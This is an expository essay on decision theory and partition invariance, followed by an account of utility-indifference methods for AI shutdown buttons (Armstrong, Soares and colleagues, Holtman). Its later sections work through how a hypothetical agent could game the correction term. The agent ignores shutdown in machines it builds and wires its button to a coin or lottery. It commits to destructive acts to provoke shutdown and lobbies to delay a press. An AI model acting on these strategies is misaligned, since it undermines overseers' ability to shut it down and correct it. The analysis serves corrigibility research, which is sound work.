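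Evidential decision theorists reply with the tickle defence. A realistic classmate would notice his own inclination to study, and he would already learn from it what sort of person he is. Studying would then give him no further evidence that he will pass, so idling would come out better by Jeffrey's formula. This is plausible for people who know their own motives well, but someone who doesn't could still take his choice as evidence.

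### Dependency hypotheses

In 1981 Lewis identified partitions on which the fixed-probability formula is safe. Their cells are *dependency hypotheses*, each a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend, and do not depend, causally on what he does now. If $K$ ranges over these hypotheses, the expected utility of an act is

$$U(A) = \sum_K P(K)\,V(A \,\&\, K).$$

The columns of the three-state table are dependency hypotheses. "Passes only by studying" means that the student would pass if he studied and fail if he idled. (A fourth hypothesis, that he would pass only by idling, has probability 0.) Each hypothesis can have the same probability whichever act he chooses, because it already specifies how the outcome depends on his act. He can influence whether he passes, but not which hypothesis is true.

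Lewis required only that the states be causally independent of the acts. For the classmate, "passes either way" is more likely given that he studies, but Lewis's formula uses that state's unconditional probability of 0.5 in both rows. The formula therefore favours idling for him and studying for the student.

It may be that nothing settles what the result would be. Suppose that somebody will draw the exam questions by lot, after the student has decided whether to study. There might then be no fact about whether he would pass if he studied, only a chance that he would. Lewis therefore let dependency hypotheses specify chances. Say the student thinks the exam is equally likely to be easy or hard:

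| | Easy exam (0.5) | Hard exam (0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 0.9 chance of passing: 7 | 0.5 chance of passing: 3 | **5** |
| Idle | 0.4 chance of passing: 4 | no chance of passing: 0 | 2 |

This raises the question of what the chances should be chances of. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, explains that Lewis used what he called a *rich* partition. A partition of states $S$ is rich if, for every act and every dependency hypothesis,

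$$V(A \,\&\, S \,\&\, K) = V(A \,\&\, S).$$

A partition is rich if, once the agent knows the act and the state, learning the dependency hypothesis would tell him nothing more that matters to him. "Pass" and "fail" form a rich partition for the student, since studying and passing is worth 8 whether or not he would have passed anyway. If he would be annoyed to learn that he had studied for nothing, the partition would not be rich, and the states would also have to specify whether he was annoyed.

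Assuming fixed probabilities can be a mistake even on a rich partition. "Pass" and "fail" form a rich partition for the student, but he went wrong by treating their probabilities as fixed. Lewis used rich partitions to build dependency hypotheses, each of which specifies, for every act, the chance of every cell in a rich partition. The cells must also describe events distinct from the choice itself.

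Gallow proves that the student will get the same verdict from the table with two chancy hypotheses and from any refinement of it, provided both partitions meet two conditions. The act and the hypothesis must together determine the chances, and the agent's probability for any result, given an act and a hypothesis, must equal its chance. The second condition is easy to violate. If the student splits "easy exam" into "easy exam, and I pass" and "easy exam, and I fail", he is certain to pass in one of the new cells, although his chance of passing was 0.9 or 0.4 depending on what he did. If he then gives the new cells probabilities that don't depend on what he does, he repeats the mistake of the pass/fail table.

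### The partition theorems of Sobel and Joyce

Lewis made the fixed-probability formula reliable by restricting what can count as a state. Two other causal decision theorists, Howard Sobel and James Joyce, looked for formulas that work without this restriction.

Sobel began with whole worlds. If $P(A \to w)$ is the probability that $w$ would be actual if the agent did $A$, then

$$U(A) = \sum_w P(A \to w)\,u(w).$$

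Nobody can carry out this sum, so Sobel asked which calculations with coarser states would give the same result. He proved two partition theorems. One of them holds only for certain partitions and uses the utility of the act in conjunction with each state, as an ordinary table does. The other holds for every partition:

$$U(A) = \sum_i P(S_i)\,U(A \text{ given } S_i).$$

This differs from the similar-looking rule that misled the student, because "$A$ given $S$" is not the same as "$A$ and $S$". Armendt (1986) illustrates the difference in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory* with illness and insurance. On the hypothesis that I am in hospital with a serious illness, I am very keen to have medical insurance, but on the hypothesis that I have insurance, I am not at all keen to be in hospital. The conjunction is the same each time (I am seriously ill in hospital and have insurance), so its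 value can't be what I am judging in both cases.

In the exam example, the student has to ask what idling would lead to, given that he will in fact pass. His probability of passing, 0.5, is the sum of 0.2 for passing either way and 0.3 for needing to study and doing so. Given that he will pass, the probability that he would still have passed by idling is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Idling is therefore worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 given that he will pass, whereas the outcome in which he idles and passes is worth 10. His probability of failing, also 0.5, is the sum of 0.3 for failing either way and 0.2 for needing to study but idling. Given that he will fail, the probability that he would have passed by studying is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so studying is worth 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2.

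| | Given a pass (0.5) | Given a fail (0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 8 | 2 | **5** |
| Idle | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The states and their probabilities are the same as in the original table, but the verdict is now correct, and studying even dominates idling. However, filling in the cells takes work, and the student needed everything in the three-state table to do it. The theorem is probably more useful for relating theories than for making decisions.

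Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, takes a different approach, which he had set out at length in a book the year before. He keeps the utility of the act and state together, as Jeffrey does, and changes the probabilities. They come from an operation called *imaging*. To image on studying, one takes the probability of each world in which the student idles and moves it to the world, or worlds, that would have been actual if he had studied. The student begins with a probability of 0.42 for studying and passing. Imaging adds 0.08 from worlds in which he idles and passes, and 0.20 from worlds in which he idles and fails but would have passed by studying. The total is 0.7. If $P^A$ stands for the probabilities after imaging on $A$, Joyce's formula is

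$$U(A) = \sum_i P^A(S_i)\,U(A \,\&\, S_i), \qquad U(A \,\&\, S_i) = \sum_w P^A(w \mid S_i)\,u(w).$$

This is Jeffrey's formula with $P^A$ in place of the conditional probabilities, so the same proof of invariance applies. For the student it yields 5 and 2 on any partition. For the classmate, imaging on studying moves the probability of each world in which he idles and fails to one in which he studies and fails. His probability of passing stays at 0.5, so idling scores 5 and studying scores 3. Joyce concludes that evidential and causal decision theorists agree on the equation and disagree only about how to suppose that one performs an act.

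The causal theories differ in how much they assume is settled about what would happen. The simplest, which Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed, needs a fact about which outcome each act would lead to. Gallow shows how the theory goes wrong when there is no such fact. Suppose you can pay \$100 for a bet that pays \$1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, then "you would lose \$99" and "you would lose \$100" are both false. Each has probability zero, so the bet has zero utility, and the theory wrongly permits you to take it.

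Lewis's theory needs only facts about what the chances would be, which solves the problem of the coin. Joyce doubted that even these facts always exist. If you had one more child than you ever actually have, he asked, what would be the chance of her becoming a dentist? Sobel and Joyce can allow that there is no such chance, but they must still assume a rule that takes each pair of a world and an act and assigns it a probability distribution over worlds in which the agent performs that act. Gallow proves that their theory agrees with Lewis's when the counterfactual chances exist, the rule matches them, and the agent has no inside information about the future.

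### The costs of redescribing the states

The step from the pass/fail table to the three-state table works quite generally. An analyst lists the possible results of each act and makes every combination of results a state. The states are then causally independent of the acts, because each already contains the world's response to every one of them. For the agent with the shutdown button, the combinations with positive probability might be these:

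| How the programmers would respond | Probability | Agent leaves the button alone | Agent tries to prevent a press | Agent tries to cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press in any case | 0.1 | press | press | press |
| Press unless talked out of it | 0.4 | press | no press | press |
| Press only if alarmed | 0.4 | no press | no press | press |
| Never press | 0.1 | no press | no press | no press |

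Reading down the columns gives the original probabilities of a press, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, so each act keeps its original expected utility. Savage's framework can therefore represent an agent that interferes with its button.

The number of states, however, grows very quickly with the number of acts. Three acts with two possible responses each give 2³ = 8 combinations, of which the table needs only four. Twenty such acts give more than a million, and ten acts with 100 possible results each give 10²⁰. The agent also has to assign probabilities it doesn't need. If it instead treated the programmers' responses to the three acts as independent, "press in any case" would have a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045, but each act would still have the same probability of a press and the same expected utility.

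Brian Skyrms's version of causal decision theory avoids much of this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he separates the factors outside the agent's influence, $K_i$, from those it may influence, $C_j$:

$$U(A) = \sum_i P(K_i) \sum_j P(C_j \mid K_i \,\&\, A)\,u(C_j \,\&\, K_i \,\&\, A).$$

The table of easy and hard exams has this form. The student needs only a probability of passing for each act and each kind of exam, not an opinion on what would have happened under each act with each possible draw of questions.

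The remedy also doesn't remove the impossible acts from Savage's theory. With three states and four outcomes, there are 4³ = 64 functions from states to outcomes, and the student can perform only two of them. One of the others assigns "passes without studying" to the state "fails either way", but by definition he can't pass in that state, whatever he does. Joyce objects that theories like Savage's can derive unique probabilities from preferences only by making very implausible assumptions about how many such prospects the agent can compare.

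Counting whatever the agent can make true as an act would not help, as Schwarz explains in *Overlapping acts*. Suppose the student would in fact pass either way. By idling, he makes this statement true: if he would pass either way, he passes without effort, and if he would fail either way, he becomes a famous scholar. The part about fame is true only because its condition isn't met. The student can make the statement true whenever he likes, but it would be absurd to choose it for the sake of the fame. The list of states and outcomes doesn't determine which functions from states to outcomes are real options, so these have to be specified separately.

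The most serious drawback is that the analyst needs causal beliefs before drawing the table. Skyrms (1990) acknowledges this, describing the choice of states as an exercise of causal judgment. Ellery Eells, a defender of evidential decision theory, objected that agents can't reasonably be expected to work out which factors lie outside their influence and which are causally relevant to the outcome. Armendt replies that finding the right partition is an empirical task, and that a partition is right if it fits the agent's own beliefs about the problem. He also tries to state, in terms of preferences alone, sufficient conditions for a partition to be suitable.

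The agent doesn't have to be certain of the causal facts either. Armendt points out that it can include rival causal stories among its states, an idea he traces to Savage. Suppose the student isn't sure whether studying works as in the three-state table, where studying is worth 5 and idling 2, or is merely a sign of ability, in which case studying is worth 3 and idling 5. If he gives the first view a probability of 0.8, the expected utility of studying is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6, and that of idling is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6. He should study if this probability is above 0.4. This answers much of Eells's objection, but it doesn't help an agent that has never thought of the true causal story.

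### Is partition invariance a requirement?

The main argument for requiring invariance is that several accurate tables can describe the same decision problem, and the problem itself doesn't determine which one to use. If studying maximises expected utility on one accurate table and idling does so on another, having the highest expected utility on some accurate table isn't enough to make an act the right choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that invariance gives expected utility more explanatory power, since an act's value then doesn't depend on how somebody chose to describe the situation.

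Joyce says invariance is "not an optional virtue". Savage's formula is sure to be correct only for what Savage called grand-world decisions, in which the act and the state settle everything the agent cares about. Real people face small-world decisions, in which some of it remains unsettled. The student writes 10 for passing, but passing might lead to a good career or a dull one, and a student who passes after studying may be better prepared for next year's course. The 10 is an average over such possibilities, and the average may depend on the act. Joyce argues that only an invariant theory can handle tables that leave these possibilities open.

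Lewis accepted the loss of full invariance, and he had a reasonable defence. He had a principled reason for his choice of partitions, since dependency hypotheses describe exactly what the agent can't influence. His theory is also less exposed to the small-world problem than Savage's, because $V(A \,\&\, K)$ is a value in Jeffrey's sense and the agent may therefore divide the remaining possibilities within each dependency hypothesis as it likes. This also supports Joyce's claim that causal decision theorists need Jeffrey's formula even if they reject his advice about what to choose.

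One contributor to the forum discussion *Decision theory and partition dependence* is more sceptical, calling invariance "just a cosmetic difference". The contributor argues that any causal theory needs causal information from somewhere. In Lewis's theory it enters through the choice of partition, and in an invariant theory it enters through the probabilities of what would happen if the agent acted. One can calculate those probabilities from suitable states, and can apparently recover the states from the probabilities by collecting every event that has the same probability whichever act the agent performs.

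This seems right about the amount of causal knowledge the agent needs. Invariance alone is also not much of an achievement, since a rule that gave every act a value of zero would be invariant. But the two kinds of theory allow different mistakes. The student knew that he had an even chance of passing, and he could have known exactly how much studying would help, yet the fixed-probability formula still led him to idle because his columns had the wrong headings. With Joyce's formula, the same headings would have done no harm.

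## How utility indifference is constructed

Armstrong's original correction term, from 2010, makes the agent indifferent to a random event that decides whether a shutdown signal arrives. The version that Soares and colleagues published in 2015 makes the agent indifferent to whether the shutdown button is pressed.

### A random event on the wire

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI system whose motives its makers don't fully understand. A person sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the system if it turns against people. A capable system would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before it did anything suspicious. If it were indifferent to the explosion, it probably wouldn't do this, because the extra steps would give its plan more ways to fail.

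Armstrong wanted a way to make the system indifferent that works even if nobody understands its utility function. The obvious method, giving the system's destruction the same utility as a successful defection, requires the makers to know the utility of defection, and if they knew that, they could simply lower it.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates the arrangement with a shutdown button. Pressing the button sends a signal along a wire, where a random event $X$ either lets the signal through ($X = 1$) or blocks it ($X = 0$). The designers make a block extremely unlikely, so that shutdown almost always works, and they change the utility function so that the agent values the two results equally. They have to define only $X$, which is much simpler than defining what it means for somebody to press the button.

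### Grouping worlds by their history

Armstrong's first idea was to take the average utility of all worlds with $X = 0$, subtract the average for all worlds with $X = 1$, and add the difference to the utility of every world with $X = 1$. In the blog post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, he credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with finding the flaw. Suppose there are four equally likely worlds. The two with $X = 0$ have utilities 2 and 0, and the two with $X = 1$ both have utility 0. The averages are 1 and 0, so the method adds 1 to each world with $X = 1$, which makes the agent indifferent. But if the agent then learns something that rules out the second world of each pair, it is no longer indifferent, because $X = 0$ now has utility 2 and $X = 1$ has utility 1.

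The 2010 construction avoids this by comparing only worlds that have the same history up to $X$. All the worlds that share one such history form a group $E$, which has two parts: $E_1$, where $X = 1$, and $E_0$, where $X = 0$. Write $u$ for the original utility function and $U(S)$ for the average utility of the worlds in a set $S$, weighted by their probabilities given $S$. The new utility function $v$ is the same as $u$ except in $E_1$, where

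$$v(w) = u(w) - U(E_1) + U(E_0).$$

In Bostrom's example, suppose that the first worlds of the two pairs share one history and the second worlds share another. The method adds 2 to the first world with $X = 1$ and nothing to the second world with $X = 1$. Learning which history is actual no longer upsets the balance between the pairs, because it eliminates both worlds with the other history.

To see how the formula works, take the group of worlds in which the programmers have just pressed the button in the middle of a job. Let the signal have a probability of 0.9 of getting through. (Armstrong would make it much closer to 1.)

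| World | Probability | Original utility $u$ | New utility $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal gets through, programmers save the unfinished work | 0.30 | 6 | 14 |
| Signal gets through, unfinished work is lost | 0.60 | 0 | 8 |
| Signal fails, agent completes the job well | 0.08 | 12 | 12 |
| Signal fails, agent completes the job badly | 0.02 | 2 | 2 |

The average original utility is (0.3 × 6 + 0.6 × 0)/0.9 = 2 if the signal gets through, and (0.08 × 12 + 0.02 × 2)/0.1 = 10 if it fails. The formula therefore adds −2 + 10 = 8 to the utility of each of the first two worlds, and their new average is (0.3 × 14 + 0.6 × 8)/0.9 = 10.

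The two averages come out equal in every group, because adding a constant to all the worlds in $E_1$ adds the same constant to their average. If $V$ is the average of the new utilities,

$$V(E_1) = U(E_1) - U(E_1) + U(E_0) = U(E_0) = V(E_0).$$

The agent still prefers saving the unfinished work to losing it, by the same 6 units as before. But the group is now worth 10 whatever the probability that the signal gets through. With the original utilities, it was worth 2.8 at a probability of 0.9 and would have been worth 6 at 0.5. Armstrong concludes that the agent's decisions before $X$ will not depend on this probability.

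Armstrong also gives a method that doesn't use averages. It pairs each world in which the signal gets through with the world that differs only in $X$, and copies the utility from the second to the first. The method is simple to state, but worlds keep diverging after $X$, so it's hard to say which world with a running agent corresponds to a given world in which somebody has blown the agent up.

### Why the event should be a quantum measurement

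Mathematically, $X$ can be anything uncertain, even a future stock price. Armstrong recommended a quantum measurement because its probability stays constant. An ordinary coin toss may be uncertain only because the agent knows too little, so an agent that knew more might be able to predict it.

The formula would also break if the agent could predict the signal with certainty. In the example, the average utility if the signal fails is 1/0.1 = 10. If the agent learned that a failure was ten times less likely, the average would be 0.1/0.01, still 10. But if it became certain that the signal would get through, the average would be 0/0, which is undefined, because the agent would be averaging over worlds it considers impossible. Armstrong warned that this might cause errors, depending on the implementation, and suggested a coin toss in a chaotic environment as the next best choice. For the same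 reason, the designers shouldn't reduce the probability of a block to zero, although that would make the shutdown more reliable.

### How the modified agent behaves

Since every group is worth $U(E_0)$, the agent acts as if the signal were sure to fail. A commenter on Armstrong's blog post pointed out that the designers could get the same behaviour by setting the agent's probability for $X = 1$ to zero. Armstrong agreed, but preferred to leave the agent with true beliefs. A very intelligent system might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs, and since it would still prefer $X = 0$ to $X = 1$, it might correct those beliefs.

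Armstrong illustrates the behaviour in the comment thread *What is the mathematical implementation of indifference?* with a system that makes paperclips. It can misbehave and make 1,000 before its operators set off the explosives, or behave and make 999. Either way, it would make two more if it survived. Misbehaving is worth 1,002 to the indifferent system, because the system counts the two paperclips it would make if the explosives failed. Behaving is worth 1,001. The system could also remove the explosives before misbehaving, but this has a 50 per cent chance of reducing its output by one paperclip and is therefore worth 1,001.5. The system misbehaves openly and leaves the explosives in place, so its operators can destroy it.

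Indifference leaves one way of stopping the system intact, but it doesn't make the system behave well. If removing the explosives took no effort or resources, the system would have no preference between removing them and leaving them, and its choice would depend on how it breaks ties. Armstrong accepts that the system also has no reason to protect the button and might dismantle it for raw materials.

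The same commenter doubted that the original scheme would help much. The operators might have other ways of stopping the system, such as calling the power plant, and the system isn't indifferent to those. It would still try not to alarm the operators, and would seem cooperative until it could defeat every other countermeasure. Armstrong replied that the explosives might make little difference to the eventual outcome, but that the system might deal with the other countermeasures first, giving people some time. This benefit is modest and depends on somebody noticing what the system is doing.

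### The 2015 correction term

Soares and colleagues adapted the idea to their three-step model (first act, observation, second act) and left out the random event on the wire. Their combined utility function is

$$U(a_1, o, a_2) = \begin{cases} U_N(a_1, o, a_2) & \text{if there is no press,} \\ U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + f(a_1) & \text{if there is a press,} \end{cases}$$

where

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}\,; a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}\,; a_1].$$

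The first term of $f$ compensates the agent for the work it can't do after a press, which removes its reason to prevent one. The second term deducts the utility the agent expects from shutting down, which removes its reason to cause a press.

The definition is not circular, even though the expectations in $f$ depend on the agent's second act, which depends on $U$, which contains $f$. By the time the agent chooses its second act, it has already performed the first, so after a press $f(a_1)$ is a constant added to the utility of every option and can't change which option is best. The designers can therefore work out the best response to a press from $U_S$ alone, and then use it to calculate $f$.

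To find the expected utility of a first act $a$, let $q$ be the probability of a press if the agent performs it. Then

$$E[U; a] = (1 - q)\,E[U_N \mid \text{no press}\,; a] + q\,\bigl(E[U_S \mid \text{press}\,; a] + f(a)\bigr).$$

Substituting the definition of $f$ cancels the two terms in $U_S$, so that

$$E[U; a] = (1 - q)\,E[U_N \mid \text{no press}\,; a] + q\,E[U_N \mid \text{no press}\,; a] = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}\,; a].$$

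Neither $q$ nor $U_S$ appears in the result. The agent ranks its first acts by how well its normal work will go if nobody presses the button.

The agent that could leave the button alone or interfere with it, for which shutdown had a utility of 2, now has these values:

| First act | Probability of a press | Value of work if no press | Correction $f$ | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 10 | 8 | **10** |
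| Prevent the press | 0.1 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Cause the press | 0.9 | 9 | 7 | 9 |

Either kind of interference is now worth 1 less to the agent than leaving the button alone. The correction also adjusts when the agent's prospects change. If a lottery win raises the value of its work to 30, $f$ for leaving the button alone rises to 28, so leaving it alone is worth 30 and preventing the press is worth 29. If a setback cuts the value of the work to 3, leaving the button alone is worth 3 and causing the press is worth 2.

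Soares and colleagues summarise the results in three theorems. After a press, the agent chooses its second act as an agent with the utility function $U_S$ would (Theorem 3). It prefers whichever first act has the higher expected normal utility given no press, so it won't give up any of that utility to change the probability of a press (Theorem 4). It chooses its first act exactly as an agent with the utility function $U_N$ would if that agent believed that nobody would press the button, and if nobody does, it also chooses its second act as that agent would (Theorem 5). The agent therefore shuts down when told to and otherwise maximises $U_N$, if "otherwise" means "given that nobody presses the button".

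In the same year, Armstrong extended the method from shutdown to any change of values. When a signal replaces a utility function $u$ with another, $v$, the agent's new utility is $v$, minus the expected value of $v$ given that the signal gets through, plus the expected value of $u$ given that something blocks it. The agent pursues $u$ until the signal arrives and $v$ afterwards, and it gains nothing by speeding up or delaying the change.

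### Where the constructions assume independence

The algebra in both versions allows the agent to change the probability of the event. Armstrong's group is worth 10 at any probability strictly between 0 and 1, and in the 2015 version $q$ can differ for each first act. However, both versions require that the agent cannot influence the relation between the event and everything else.

In his 2010 report, Armstrong makes this assumption when he combines groups. No agent can keep track of every possible history, so he wanted the agent to be able to apply one correction to many groups together and refine it later. His proof that this works assumes that $X$ is independent of all earlier events. Suppose two equally likely groups have values of 20 and 0 after their separate corrections. If $X = 1$ has a probability of 0.9 in both, the combined worlds with $X = 1$ have an average utility of 10, and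 so do those with $X = 0$. But if the probability is 0.9 in the better group and 0.5 in the worse one, the averages are about 12.9 and 3.3, so the combination is unbalanced even though each group is still balanced.

Armstrong's 2015 paper allows any grouping of worlds, provided that no evidence the agent could receive before $X$ changes the relative probabilities of worlds in the same group. The condition covers only evidence, but the proof also requires that "none of the agent's decisions can affect" those probabilities.

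The correction term of Soares and colleagues is what Armstrong's formula yields if the press replaces $X$ and all the histories that begin with the same first act form a single group. It therefore combines histories in just the way that requires independence. A quantum measurement could provide this independence, but a press usually can't, because programmers decide whether to press the button by looking at what has happened. If $e$ stands for everything else that affects the value of the agent's work, the assumption is that

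$$P(e \mid \text{no press}\,; a) = P(e\,; a)$$

for every first act $a$. When this holds, $E[U_N \mid \text{no press}\,; a]$ is simply what the agent's work would be worth, on average, if the programmers left it to carry on. When it doesn't hold, the agent counts only the cases in which nobody presses the button, and it may be able to choose which cases those are, as Soares and colleagues show with a coin and a mechanical arm.

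Armstrong makes the same distinction in the comment thread, using the example of a system that is trying to cure cancer. The system is indifferent to whether the explosives go off only if its ability to find a cure is independent of whether they work. It is indifferent to whether people trigger them only if that ability is also independent of people's decision. A random event on the wire can guarantee the first kind of independence but not the second.

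The 2015 version also has the zero-over-zero problem, and without a random event on the wire, the probability of a press can reach 1. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, ran into this when simulating a car factory run by an agent that predicts the future perfectly. Petrol cars are worth 2 each until people press a button to stop their production, and −2 afterwards, while electric cars are always worth 1. The agent can give up one car in ten to lobby for an earlier or later press. Just before the press, the agent is certain that the button will be pressed, so its expected utility given no press is undefined. Holtman had the simulator treat undefined values as zero, and the agent lobbied to delay the press, much as it did without any correction. The details of the lobbying may depend on how Holtman chose to extend a three-step model to a factory that runs for 25 steps,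 but the division by zero does not. Later versions based on rewards avoid dividing by zero by calculating the correction from the moment of the press.

### The agent will not pay to keep shutdown working

Another defect does not depend on the agent's influence over whether the shutdown button is pressed. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for its heavy machinery. With a little extra effort, it could write the software so that the machines halt safely when somebody presses the button. Suppose this effort lowers the value of its normal work from 10 to 9.9, while machines that keep running after a press would be a disaster, with a utility of −1,000 under $U_S$.

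| Software | Value of work if no press | $U_S$ after a press | Correction $f$ | Corrected utility after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines stop on command | 9.9 | 2 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Machines ignore the command | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | **10** |

The agent lets the machines ignore the command. Theorem 6 shows more generally that the agent prefers one act to another if it is better by any amount when the button is not pressed, however much worse it is under $U_S$ when the button is pressed. Arbital attributes this to the minus sign in front of $U_S$ in the correction term. Anything that makes a shutdown go worse also makes the correction larger, so the agent expects the correction to offset the damage in full.

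Making the press independent of the agent's acts would not help. If the programmers used a quantum measurement to decide, so that they pressed the button with probability 0.5 whatever software the agent wrote, the two options would still be worth 9.9 and 10.

Soares and colleagues trace the defect to a conflict between two of their own desiderata. The agent should build only machines that obey shutdown commands, but it should otherwise maximise $U_N$. An agent that behaves exactly like a $U_N$-maximiser until the shutdown button is pressed won't use any resources to make its machines obedient. It isn't clear how much it should use for this. An agent that had to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

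They also say that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but it's hard to see how. Each of his groups is worth $U(E_0)$, the average utility if the signal fails, so damage that occurs only if the signal gets through doesn't count against any earlier decision. Armstrong, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, writes that his agent would sacrifice anything it may value in future for a tiny gain now, and that indifference requires this. In 2010 he had been more hopeful about systems that rewrite their own utility functions. He expected an indifferent system to replace its utility function only with another indifferent one, though he admitted this wasn't certain. Theorem 6 suggests that it would do so only if it lost nothing by keeping the indifference.

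*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a cruder version that does even worse. The agent's reward for shutting down equals the reward it would expect if it carried on from the point at which it encounters the button. The agent would avoid reaching that point if it could get slightly more reward that way, for example by using the button's parts for something else.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove that utility indifference can produce an agent that obeys the shutdown requests it receives and does no net harm, but only under four conditions:

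- Whatever first act the agent finds best on the assumption of no request, its human overseer will still ask for a shutdown whenever one is needed.
- After any such act, the agent can still shut down completely, together with any agents it has built.
- Under every policy, both a request and the absence of one have a positive probability.
- Shutting down never does harm on average.

The second condition assumes that the agent hasn't built machines that ignore the command. The third rules out the division by zero. Designers would therefore have to ensure by other means that the conditions hold before they could rely on indifference.

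Holtman attributes part of the failure to the model in *Corrigibility*, where the utility function lies outside the world and nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman puts the function inside the world, revises the correction term, and proves that the resulting agent meets all five desiderata as long as the world contains no forces strong enough to break its safety features. But a later paper by Holtman describes an agent that provably meets all the desiderata and yet is less open to correction than people would want.

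*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy the five desiderata across a whole class of decision problems. This doesn't contradict Holtman's result, because the agent in that class can overwrite its rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any reward it could otherwise earn, whereas Holtman's agent judges such changes by its current reward function. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for modifying any goal to satisfy four of the desiderata, but it needs a separate extension to make the agent build only machines that also accept shutdown.

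## What happens when the agent can correlate the event with others

With the 2015 correction term, the agent ranks its first acts by $E[U_N \mid \text{no press}\,; a]$, the average value of its normal work over the cases where nobody presses the button. The agent gains nothing from just making a press more or less likely. But if it can influence which cases end in a press, it can raise this average without doing its work better.

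### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues show this with an agent whose success depends on the toss of a fair coin. Under $U_N$, heads is worth 10 and tails is worth 0. The agent can just watch the coin, or it can first build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Suppose nobody else will press the button, and shutting down is worth 2 under $U_S$.

| First act | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
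|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the coin | agent keeps working: 10 | agent keeps working: 0 | 5 |
| Build the arm | agent keeps working: 10 | agent shuts down: 2 + 8 | **10** |

If the agent only watches, its work without a press is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 on average. If it builds the arm, there is no press only when the coin lands heads, so the average is 10. The correction is then 10 − 2 = 8. This raises the value of shutting down on tails to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm.

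The arm has no effect on the coin, which still lands tails half the time. The programmers gain nothing either, since on heads they get the same work as before, and on tails the agent has switched itself off. The gain of 5 comes entirely from the correction, which compensates the agent on tails for losing work worth 10, although the work it lost was worth 0.

This doesn't contradict the theorem that the agent won't give up any normal utility to change the probability of a press. In the theorem, normal utility means its average given no press, and the arm raises that average. The agent would sacrifice real work to build the arm. If construction used so much material that heads was worth only 6, the agent would still score 6 with the arm and 5 without it, although the average value of the work the programmers receive would fall from 5 to 3.

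The agent gains only by choosing which cases end in a press, not by changing the probability of a press. A device that ignored the coin and pressed the button at random half the time would give a press the same probability as the arm does, 0.5. But half the unpressed cases would then be tails, and the score would be 5.

A formula separates the work from the sorting. Let $W$ be what the agent's normal work would be worth if nobody interrupted it, and let $N$ be 1 if there is no press and 0 if there is one. Then

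$$E[W \mid \text{no press}\,; a] = E[W\,; a] + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(W, N\,; a)}{P(\text{no press}\,; a)}.$$

The covariance is the average of $W \times N$ minus the product of their separate averages, and it is positive if the button tends to stay unpressed when the work goes well. For the arm, it is 5 − 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. Dividing this by 0.5 gives a bonus of 5 on top of the true average of 5. If the press is independent of everything that affects the work, the bonus is zero for every act.

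Fixing the probability of a press doesn't stop an agent from correlating the press with other events. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proves a theorem about unriggable events, whose probability the agent can't change. An agent that acts as if such an event were impossible behaves exactly like one that receives a constant reward $c$ whenever the event happens. Suppose a press has a probability of 0.5 in any case, but the agent can decide before the toss whether the press will be random or will coincide with tails. The agent that acts as if a press were impossible scores these options at 5 and 10, and the agent with the constant reward scores them at 0.5$c$ + 2.5 and 0.5$c$ + 5. The two agents behave alike, but both choose to have the press coincide with tails.

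### An infinite improbability drive

The denominator in the formula makes very unlikely successes especially attractive. Suppose the agent's ordinary work is worth 10, and a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a one-in-a-million chance of winning a prize worth 1,000. Buying the ticket has an expected value of 9.001, so an ordinary maximiser doesn't buy it. But the agent could buy the ticket and build a device that presses its button unless the ticket wins. The button then stays unpressed only if the ticket wins, so this plan scores 1,009. In 999,999 cases out of a million, the programmers are left with a losing ticket and an agent that has shut itself down.

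Alignment researchers call this an *infinite improbability drive*, after the spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The agent behaves as if connecting its button to the lottery could make the ticket win. Lengthening the odds to one in a billion would not lower the score, because the agent counts only the cases in which it wins. If it can connect the button to anything it might observe, it values a plan as highly as the best outcome that has any chance of following. In effect, it has stopped maximising expected utility and adopted the rule decision theorists call maximax.

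Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which critics say recommends managing the news. Once the arm is in place, the absence of a press is good evidence of heads, and the agent acts to obtain that evidence. A reader commenting on Armstrong's *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* points out that the improbability drive is a problem for the version of indifference that conditions on the press, but not for a causal version.

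An agent that can't reach its button might get the programmers to press it. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that commits itself to destructive acts whenever it gets a disappointing result, so that the programmers will shut it down. The programmers needn't be very reliable for this to pay. Suppose the agent arranges to do damage on tails, which lowers the value of that case from 0 to −20, and that the programmers respond with a probability of 0.9. The cases without a press are then heads, with a probability of 0.5, and tails with unresponsive programmers, with a probability of 0.05. The score is

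$$\frac{0.5 \times 10 + 0.05 \times (-20)}{0.55} \approx 7.3,$$

which is better than the 5 for watching. With these probabilities the agent would accept any amount of damage below 45.

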